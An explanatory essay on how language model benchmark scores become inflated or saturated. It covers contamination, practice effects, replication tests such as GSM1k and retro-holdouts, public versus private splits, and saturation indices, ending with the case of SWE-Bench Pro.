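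The people who chose GPQA and MuSR for a public leaderboard thought that models were unlikely to have seen their questions. Newer models led on both anyway, and practice on other questions removed the lead. Keeping test questions out of the training data doesn't stop models from practicing for the test.

Recent progress looks much smaller when models have had equal practice at the type of task. One way to measure progress is to plot the best benchmark score reached at each level of compute, once for older models and once for all models. The area between the two curves shows how much scores have improved for the same compute. After equal practice, that area was about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

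### When every model practices first

Practice also changed the models' ranking. On MMLU, models moved by 4.8 places on average, and one moved by 16. If benchmarks disagree about which models are best partly because of uneven practice, giving every model the same practice should make the benchmarks agree more.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning every model on that benchmark's own training questions. This took 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

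They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares models two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Of the six pairs, two (A and B, C and D) are ordered differently and four are ordered the same way, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

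Average agreement across all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 with practice. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 24 percent of model pairs in opposite orders before practice and 12 percent afterward. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The biggest outlier before practice was NQ-Open, a question-answering test, whose average agreement with the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Even the two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed only modestly before practice, at 0.55, and their agreement rose to 0.84.

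After practice, a single combined score also captured more of the differences among models. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation among models. Zhang and colleagues found that this combination explained 70 percent of the variance before practice and 86 percent after it. Among Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74 to 93 percent. A model's score on this combination rises with its pretraining compute.

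Fine-tuning might create the agreement in rankings instead of revealing it. To check, the researchers measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. Base models' ranking on this measure before any practice agreed well with their ranking on the benchmarks after practice (average tau 0.78), so the shared ranking is unlikely to be just a product of fine-tuning. For models that had already been through instruction training, the average tau was only 0.51, so the check is much less reassuring for the kind of model most people use.

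Some of the extra agreement may still come from ranks becoming less random. A very small model often scores close to random guessing, so luck determines much of its rank. If practice lifts such models above guessing, benchmarks would agree more even if no model had started with an unfair advantage.

### What equal practice can hide

It is roughly right to call the newer models' lead on MMLU inflation if the aim is to measure knowledge, because the lead disappeared when only the form of the questions changed. GSM8K is harder to interpret, because working through 600,000 math problems is more like taking a course than getting used to an exam. If one model already knows how to solve word problems and another learns it from the course, they will end up with similar scores, but the first model's earlier lead reflected a difference in skill.

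The 19 points are therefore valuable to a company that needs help with word problems, even if they are weak evidence about reasoning in general. The company could train an older model to the same level, but it would have to know how and pay for the training.

Zhang, in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, similarly distinguishes two kinds of user. Ordinary leaderboards are for people who will use a model as it comes, and rankings after equal practice are for people who plan to train it further. Most buyers are probably in the first group, so a model's potential matters less to them than what it can do on the day they start using it.

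Models pretrained with equal compute can also differ in value. Llama 3 8B does about as well as Llama 2 70B and took similar computing power to pretrain, so by the study's measure there was little progress. But Llama 3 8B is far cheaper to run because it has 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

A more serious limit is the range of models the researchers could test. The 56 models date from 2021 to 2024, and the 61 have at most 14 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, but these were from the same period. Fine-tuning also requires access that some commercial developers don't offer, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment on the strongest models. The range of benchmarks was narrow too. Each of the 24 had at least 1,000 training questions, and most were multiple choice. Zhang and colleagues also dropped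 six candidate benchmarks where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. None of the 24 resembled SWE-bench, so the results may not hold for long tasks of that kind.

### How far gains from practice carry over

Many developers now give models practice through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's attempts at a task and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. This setup is much like a benchmark's, so a developer can build training tasks that closely resemble a popular test without copying any of its items.

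Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that did well at math and found that most hadn't improved correspondingly in other fields. They then trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same math problems. One copy learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct answers, and another by imitating a larger model's worked solutions.

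| Average score | Before training | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four math tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Four other reasoning tests | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Four tests of conversation, instructions and the like | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Both methods improved math scores, but imitation badly hurt performance elsewhere. The gains from reinforcement seem to have carried over well, though the middle row overstates how well. About two thirds of the gain in that row came from a single planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Imitation raised the same score to 68.6. Since two such different methods both raised it that far, the original model may simply have failed to give its answers in the required form. On the other three reasoning tests, the copy trained by reinforcement still gained 15.1, 10.9 and 2.6 points from training only on math.

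A gain in math scores doesn't seem to be a reliable signal of gains in other areas. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same math problems. Reinforcement learning raised math scores every time, but the two models' scores outside math often moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming scores but not all of its other scores.

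Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after the training, with 16 attempts at each question both times. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three methods, including binary search, and the trained model used binary search all 16 times. But about one in eight of the trained model's attempts used a method that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, so the training did more than narrow the range of methods.

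Their mathematical account of this is simple in outline. In the idealized case, training keeps the methods that practice rewarded, in their original proportions, and drops the others. On a new task that resembles the practice,

chance of using a method that works = P(rewarded and works) / P(rewarded),

where both probabilities are those of the original model. Imagine a model that uses algebra 30 percent of the time, works backward 10 percent of the time and uses trial and error 60 percent of the time. Practice rewards algebra and working backward. On a new task that only algebra can solve, the chance of choosing the right method rises from 30 percent to 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent. On a task that only trial and error can solve, it falls from 60 percent to zero. The same practice can therefore help or hurt, depending on what the new task needs and what the model tended to do before.

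Transfer looks weaker still for agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in one of five simulated environments and tested them in all five. These are the results for the larger of their two models, which has 7 billion parameters:

| Training environment | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
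|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points in environments where it had trained, but only 3.4 points in others. Training did carry over to harder tasks in the same environment. After the model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

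Some of the exceptions make sense. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, and both environments require good search queries. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and WebShop doesn't, and Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on the list. That dependence would be a clear example of test-specific skill, since it raises the score in BabyAI but lowers it in WebShop.

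In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) also saw scores in unfamiliar environments fall while scores in the training environment rose. They point out that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes comes from tasks very similar to the training task, such as shopping on eBay after practicing on Amazon. They were interested in larger jumps, such as from shopping to math.

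Training in a more realistic environment didn't necessarily transfer better. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared models for simulated laboratory work better than ALFWorld, whose household tasks look much more like lab work. Liu and colleagues found that training transferred better when the environment gave the model more information to sort through and required more planning. They compared only four environments, so this pattern is suggestive at best, but they also tested part of it directly and found that adding irrelevant details to what the model saw during training improved its results in other environments.

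*From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a 2026 survey of training environments, however, reports strong transfer among math, programming and science. It attributes this to the large amount of such material in pretraining. If so, practice mostly draws out what a model has already learned. The results of the 56-model study fit that idea. Before practice, only models with about as much compute as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia did better than guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice questions, models with as little compute as the 410-million-parameter Pythia did too. The small models' earlier scores had probably understated what they knew, since they are unlikely to have learned a broad range of school subjects from so little material.

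Broad practice may also help models more on unfamiliar tasks than narrow practice does. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that models generalized better after training to find information inside a computer environment, using material that ranged from fiction and news to academic tests. Xi and colleagues trained one model in all five of their environments, and it did well in all of them. But this doesn't test transfer to an unfamiliar task, because the model had already practiced in each environment.

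## How far do scores fall on new versions of the same test?

A model that memorized a test's questions loses that advantage on new questions of the same type, but keeps what it gained from practicing that type. The drop in score from an old test to a new one made the same way is therefore a fairly direct measure of memorization, and of anything else that ties a score to one particular set of questions. Education researchers similarly compare scores on high-stakes and low-stakes exams, but the low-stakes exam usually differs in content and style, so the gap also includes the effect of practice.

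Researchers make the second test by following the original recipe as closely as they can, check that the new questions are as hard as the old ones, and then run the same models on both. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the resulting gap into three parts. If a model scores A on the old test and B on the new one, then

A − B = (A − a) + (a − b) + (b − B),

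where a is the score the model would get on an endless supply of questions made by the old recipe, and b is the same for the new recipe. The first part is how far the old test overstates the model's ability on questions of that kind, for example because the model memorized some of them or its developer tuned it on them. The second is any difference in difficulty between the recipes, and the third is luck in which new questions the researchers happened to get.

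When a score drops on a new version of a test, only the total drop is visible, not how much of it comes from harder questions, luck, or the old test overstating the model's ability. If a score drops by 8 points, but the new questions are 5 points harder and luck accounts for another point, the old test overstated the model by only 2. Adding more questions will reduce the effect of luck, but it won't correct for the difference in difficulty.

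### New pictures for old tests

By 2018, researchers had been tuning image-recognition models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures for almost ten years, and many people suspected that the scores no longer reflected real ability. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested models on new CIFAR-10 pictures and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). Their 2019 study covered more models and added ImageNet.

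For CIFAR-10, the team took 2,000 new pictures from the collection that had supplied the old ones. Two graduate students labeled them, a job that paid students had done for the original pictures. For ImageNet, the team gathered 10,000 photos uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to check what the photos showed.

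| Test and model | Old pictures | New pictures | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (the 2012 winner) | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet model slipped to third and the fourth rose to first, while AlexNet stayed in 64th place. A simple line fits the ImageNet results well:

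new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scores 70 percent on the old pictures would score about 57.5 percent on the new ones, and a model that scores 80 percent would score 68.6 percent, so the better model loses a little less. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old pictures, the later, better models should have lost more, because their developers had built on all the earlier tuning. Recht and colleagues therefore thought the new pictures were probably just harder.

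They had tried to prevent this by matching the new pictures to the old ones on the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed what its label said. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the flaw in this procedure. Only about ten workers rated each picture, so its share depended partly on luck. A high share was more often a fluke among the new pictures, because they came from an unfiltered pool with many unclear pictures, while the old ones had already survived one round of filtering.

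Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in 1,000 will land heads every time and look just like a trick coin until you flip it again. Similarly, in a simplified model of the picture matching, the new set behaves as if 29 percent of it came straight from the unfiltered pool when ten workers rate each picture, and 9 percent when 40 do.

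The researchers then had 40 workers rate each picture. Agreement averaged 85.2 percent for the old pictures and 80.7 percent for the new ones, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the original ratings. Correcting for this difference explained all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from the new pictures being harder, even though the replication was unusually careful.

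### GSM1k

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues applied the method to GSM8K, the benchmark that includes the problem about Beth's cookies. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and has to work out what selling price per share would give a total profit of $24. The answer is $44.

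Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with about as many, without help from a language model. Someone else then solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. The new answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, which can make a problem harder for models, so the team dropped another 170 problems to match the original test.

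To check the result, the researchers compared the two tests in three ways. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and people picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. They also gave 14 people 15 minutes on each test, and they solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. The researchers then ran two models whose training data predated GSM8K, and both did about as well on the new problems as on the old. GSM1k therefore looks about as hard as GSM8K, or perhaps a little easier.

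The largest drop on GSM1k was 8 points, though some later papers cite 13, from an earlier version of the study. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. With tests of this size, a model that solves 80 percent of such problems could easily show a gap of 3 points in either direction by chance, so the pattern across a family of models is more informative than any one small gap.

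Leading developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of their training data, or their models may have been good enough to solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company would be unlikely to clean the data for just one model.

The models whose scores fell could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, so its GSM8K score overstated its skill. But it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times its size.

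Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to GSM8K's text, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. The strength of this link is a little unclear, because the paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared rank correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6, but the analysis section gives 0.36 as the correlation itself. That section also reports a Kendall's tau of 0.29, which fits a correlation of 0.36 better than one of 0.6.

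Several models don't fit the pattern. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest and highest probabilities of any model tested, yet their drops were similar. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had high probabilities and hardly any drop, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have fitted their models to GSM8K indirectly, by collecting very similar training data or by using GSM8K scores to choose which checkpoint to release.

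Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k can't reveal most of the benefit of practice, though. The practice that gave newer models a 19-point lead on GSM8K should help them about as much on GSM1k, so a model could have all of that benefit and show no drop.

### Four checks on a matched test

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) set a formal standard for treating two tests as equivalent. They wrote new questions to match part of the misconceptions section of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They call such a set a retro-holdout because it serves as a held-out test but is written after the original.

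The new set had to pass four checks:

- Models from before TruthfulQA had to do about equally well on both sets.
- A language model trained to tell the sets apart had to do no better than guessing. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, against 50 for guessing.
- People who saw two old questions and a new one had to be unable to pick out the new one. They managed it 31.3 percent of the time, against 33.3 for guessing.
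- The new questions had to be about as similar to one another in meaning as the old ones were.

Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. GPT models showed little or no drop on GSM1k, so the benefit of having seen a test may depend on its subject. A strong model can use reasoning alone to work out how many cookies each person gets, but not whether a popular belief is false.

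Haimes and colleagues go too far in concluding that any statistically significant gap must come from developers gaming the test in some way. The first check found no difference in difficulty between the old and new questions, but the margin of error was 7 or 8 points for two of the three older models, so the new questions could still have been noticeably harder. This might explain part of a 16-point gap, though probably not all of it.

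They also had to leave out many of TruthfulQA's questions. Its makers had tried their first questions on a version of GPT-3 and discarded those it answered correctly. Nobody can repeat that step, because that version is no longer available. It's much easier to set questions aside when a test is first made than to reproduce the way they were written years later.

### Publishing only half the questions

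A benchmark's makers can write all the questions first, then publish a random part and keep the rest private, so that the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance. Two benchmarks from 2026 that were built this way seem to show gaps of different sizes between public and private scores.

Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 tasks for *MCP-Atlas* that require a model to use outside software, such as search engines, maps and databases, to answer a question. They split the tasks at random into 500 public and 500 private tasks and tested 20 models on both halves. The public score minus the private score ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points, and only Kimi K2.5 did better on the private half. OpenAI's models averaged 8.4 points higher on the public half, Google's 5.2, Anthropic's 4.8 and open-source models 3.8.

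Chance could explain a good part of these gaps, even though they look like the effect of leaked tasks. For a model that passes 70 percent of the tasks, a random split produces gaps with a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. All 20 models also took the same two halves, so their gaps are not independent evidence. If the public half happened to be easier, nearly all of them would do better on it, and the typical gap could be around 5 points.

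The differences between companies are harder to explain by the public half being easier. But all six OpenAI models, from the older o3 Pro to the newer GPT-5.5, had gaps between 7.0 and 9.6 points. If leaks were the main cause, the newer models should have had larger gaps, since they had more opportunity to train on the public tasks. The public half may contain more of the tasks that OpenAI's models are good at. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to investigate further, not as evidence of contamination.

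In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) found almost no gap in performance between 615 public and 205 private problems that combine several kinds of reasoning. They tested 47 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how long it reasons. Ability estimates from the two sets had a correlation of about 0.97, and the median difference was 0.13 on a scale where the best and worst configurations were about 3 apart. No model did systematically better on the public set.

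But Patel and colleagues kept all 820 problems, including the "public" ones, private until they had tested the models, so no developer could have trained on either part. Their result is a useful baseline for later models because it shows how closely scores on two parts of a benchmark agree when nobody has seen either part. It doesn't contradict MCP-Atlas, and it isn't evidence that developers avoid training on public questions.

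### When every score is too high

A correlation of 0.97 wouldn't have ruled out inflation even if GIM's problems had been public for years. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on private questions and 60, 70 and 80 on public ones. The correlation is 1, although every public score is 10 points too high. Correlation shows whether the same models do well on both sets, but adding the same number of points to every model's score doesn't change it. On ImageNet, the old and new scores lay close to a straight line even though every model scored at least 10 points lower on the new test.

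Comparing average scores on the two sets would reveal a gain shared by all the models, but only if the researchers know that the sets are equally hard. GIM's scoring method estimates each problem's difficulty from the models' own results, then judges each model by how well it does on problems of a given difficulty. If every model had memorized the public problems, the method would rate those problems as easy, and the ability estimates would show an advantage only for a model that had gained more than the others.

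Patel and colleagues can avoid this because they estimated the difficulties before anyone outside could train on the problems. If the next generation of models does better on the public part than those difficulties predict, the gain will show up even if every model shares it. The people and older models in the GSM1k study served the same purpose. Neither could have gained from a leak, so their results indicated how hard the new problems were.

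It also matters whether the private questions were ever secret. For *GreekMMLU*, Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) collected 21,805 questions from Greek school, university and professional exams, published 16,857 and kept 4,948 for a private leaderboard. They held back about 23 percent of the questions in each subject, which should keep the two parts similar. But all the questions came from publicly available testing websites and documents. The researchers think the file formats kept most of them out of ordinary training data, though they can't rule out some overlap. If a model has seen both parts, it may do equally well on both, so similar scores would prove little.

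### Newer questions and altered ones

A test can also consist of questions written after a model finished training. Mathematics contests are convenient for this because experts write new problems for them every year. A model whose training ended in January can't have memorized a contest held in February. If it does much better on past contests than on the latest one, it may have memorized some of the old problems.

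Scores from different years of a contest are hard to compare because contests are short and vary in difficulty. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, has two papers a year with 15 problems each. For a model that can solve 80 percent of such problems, the standard error is about 7 points for one year's score and about 10 points for the difference between two years, so even a 15-point drop could be luck. Running the model many times doesn't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from which problems the contest included. Students' results can show whether a year was unusually hard, though problems that are hard for people aren't always hard for models.

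New questions also stop working as a held-out test once models may have trained on them. The new TruthfulQA questions are held out only for models whose training data ends before January 1, 2024, when parts of the set began to appear online. Private questions can also leak, because researchers have to send them to a company's servers to test its models. The GSM1k team thought companies were unlikely to train on its questions, but kept a few extra problems in case they did.

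Changing old questions takes less work than writing new ones. Beth's cookie problem can become a template in which she bakes b batches of d dozen cookies for n people, and each person eats 12 × b × d / n. With four batches of two dozen and 16 people, the answer is 6. With five batches of two dozen and eight people, it's 15. A program can fill in new numbers every time it tests a model, so no exact question appears twice. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier project that did this with the MATH benchmark and found signs of substantial contamination, even in the leading models of the time.

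Altered questions detect memorized answers well, but they remove less of the benefit of memorization than a newly written test does. A model that remembers the steps of the cookie problem can apply them to any numbers, even if it couldn't have worked them out itself. The changes can also make a question harder by accident, for instance if the new numbers are larger, so researchers still need to check the difficulty.

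### The same question sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses altered questions to measure how consistent models are. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, wording or details of the picture but require the same skill. The researchers tested candidate questions on several models and kept only those that at least one model got wrong.

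The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get a whole family right, meaning no mistakes in four attempts at each of its four versions. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86 percent.

| Model | One try | Same question, four out of four | Whole family, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
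| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |

Even rare mistakes lower the stricter score sharply. The researchers ran each question six times, and a question's score is the chance that four of those six attempts, picked at random, are all correct. One mistake in six cuts that chance to a third. A family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions, so a single mistake in 24 attempts also cuts it to a third.

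The fall from 97 to 86 comes from stricter scoring of the same questions, not from score inflation. The originals and the variants were also about equally hard. Among the 12 best models, scores on the two differed by at most 4.5 points, even when a model had to be right four times out of four. This is expected, because the researchers had just written the originals and no model had had a chance to memorize them.

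The top five models' mistakes cluster on particular questions, so they get more families completely right than the roughly 60 percent expected if their mistakes were random. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. A buyer could find the first kind by trying each question once, but would often miss the second.

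Repeated runs can also separate models that look similar after a single run. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol overlapped after their first runs on 25 problems. Astra went on to solve all 25 problems in all three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three.

A lower score on an altered question can be mistaken for a sign of memorization. One question family in Humanity's First Exam has four versions of a spatial puzzle, and reviewers had confirmed that all four follow the same logic and have clear answers. Yet 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. If that version had been an altered form of a well-known question, the drop would have looked like strong evidence that the models had memorized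 the original.

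## What does a score tell us once a benchmark is saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five best scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, range from 98.2 to 99.2 percent. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its effective ceiling that it no longer separates them, as here. The effective ceiling is the highest score a model could get by doing every task properly, and it can be below 100 percent. If the answer key is wrong on 6 of a test's 100 questions, a model that answers all 100 correctly scores 94 percent.

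Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the ceiling. They call it stagnation if the scores are bunched together but not near the ceiling. If five models all score about 30 percent on a hard test, that is stagnation, and the next generation's scores may well spread out again. Slides for the study by Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a case where this happened.

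Suppose the five best models all score about 94 out of 100. They may have the skill being tested. They may have prepared for the test by memorizing questions or practicing that type of task. Or they may have answered every sound question correctly and lost the other six points to faults in the test. The leaderboard looks the same in each case, and all three probably contribute to scores on real benchmarks. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to change the questions, the type of task or the answer key.

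### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them from the release reports of major developers. For each one, they took the five highest scores they could find and calculated a saturation index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that gap.

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the random error, and near 0 when the gap is large. For the one-point gap on MATH-500, the researchers put the standard error at 3.4 points, which makes R about 0.30 and S about 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, the gap was 11.4 points and S was 0.22.

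They count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. That count depends heavily on how they estimated random error. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so the 500 questions in MATH-500 count as about 22. If all 500 counted, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index would drop to 0.14, in their "low" band. When they recalculated every benchmark's index this way, the ranking changed little, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, though the one-point gap on MATH-500 is not statistically significant by either method.

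The index also measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a high index can mean either saturation or stagnation. LiveBench, a benchmark updated regularly to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79 percent.

Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects when the researchers analyzed all the properties together. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, because a test with more questions has a smaller standard error.

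The most surprising result is that benchmarks with private test data were about as saturated as public ones. If leaked answers were the main reason benchmarks saturate, private ones should take noticeably longer to saturate, since developers can't easily train on questions they don't have.

But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study can't rule out a large benefit from secrecy. Suppose that keeping benchmarks private cuts the share that are saturated from 50 percent to 25 percent. A random sample of four private benchmarks would still include two or more saturated ones about 26 percent of the time.

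Practice also remains a possible cause of high scores, since models can practice for a test without seeing it. Saturation is different from score inflation. The saturation index would be the same whether models bunched at the top of a private test because they had mastered the task or at the top of a public one because they had memorized the answers. Keeping a test private could therefore prevent inflated scores even if the best models still scored too closely to tell apart.

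Other supposed safeguards didn't help much. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, though expert-written benchmarks seemed to resist saturation better than others of similar age. The 40 benchmarks with documented faults were saturated more often than the other 20, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so it's hard to know whether the faults contributed.

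### A signal that wears out

Age might matter even if nobody leaks or practices anything, simply because models improve and the questions stay the same. Esposito and Zhang describe this with a model in which

score = quality + bias + noise / validity.

Validity here measures how well the questions distinguish between the best models of the day. Each question contributes

weight × closeness × (1 − exposure).

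We can't tell which leading model is better from a question that they all get right or all get wrong. Closeness is greatest when a question's difficulty matches the best models' level. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the question has leaked or when developers have trained their models toward it.

This invented test has 60 easy questions, 30 medium ones and 10 hard ones, each with a weight of 0.01. Closeness is 1 if a question matches the best models' level, 0.5 if it is one level away, and 0 if two levels away. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 point before dividing by validity. The last column shows how often a model that is truly 3 points better than another gets the higher score, assuming both have the same bias and the noise follows a bell curve.

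| Level of the best models | Validity | Standard deviation of noise | Better model scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75 | 1.3 | 94% |
| Medium | 0.65 | 1.5 | 92% |
| Hard | 0.25 | 4.0 | 70% |
| Hard, with the hard questions half exposed | 0.20 | 5.0 | 66% |

The test gets much worse at ranking the best models even before any questions leak. By the time those models reach the hard level, the 60 easy questions add nothing to the test's validity, and most of what remains comes from the medium questions.

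The equation's noise term makes more sense as noise relative to the real differences between models. Taken literally, the equation isn't quite right, because random error shrinks near the top of the scale. On a test of 1,000 questions, it falls from about 1.6 points for a model that scores 50 percent to 0.3 points for one that scores 99 percent. Ranking still gets harder because the gaps between models usually shrink even faster.

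Dividing by validity also leaves the bias unchanged. New, harder questions in the same style could make the ranking more stable but still favor a model trained for that style.

Esposito and Zhang offer a theory and don't estimate the validity of any actual benchmark. They list as an open question how much reported progress reflects real improvement. Their data cover the pay of more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The premium over their main-job pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. That supports the assumption that hard questions are expensive to write, but it isn't evidence that benchmarks wear out as they describe. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Esposito*, a profile, lists Esposito as micro1's chief economist, so at least one of the two has a stake in the idea that expert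 judgment is scarce.

### How SWE-Bench Pro broke

Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing AI, designed SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe 1,865 coding tasks, 731 of them public. They left out trivial fixes, and the average human solution changes 107 lines across four files. The public tasks come from projects whose licenses discourage commercial developers from training on the code. The team also added written requirements to each task and, where needed, the names its tests expect, so that a model wouldn't fail for choosing a different name.

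OpenAI recommended the new benchmark in February 2026, when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8. By then, the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Some of that rise may come from changes in how people ran the models, since Deng and colleagues list a best score of 43.6 percent for models from 2025.

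The models were not bunched together. Vellum, a software company, reproduces a comparison that Anthropic published in June 2026:

| Model | Tasks passed (%) | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 26.1 |

If these were the top five, the saturation index would be about 0.01. The gap between the first two is small enough to be due to chance, but the other scores are far apart. A benchmark can evidently have serious problems near its maximum score and still separate most models.

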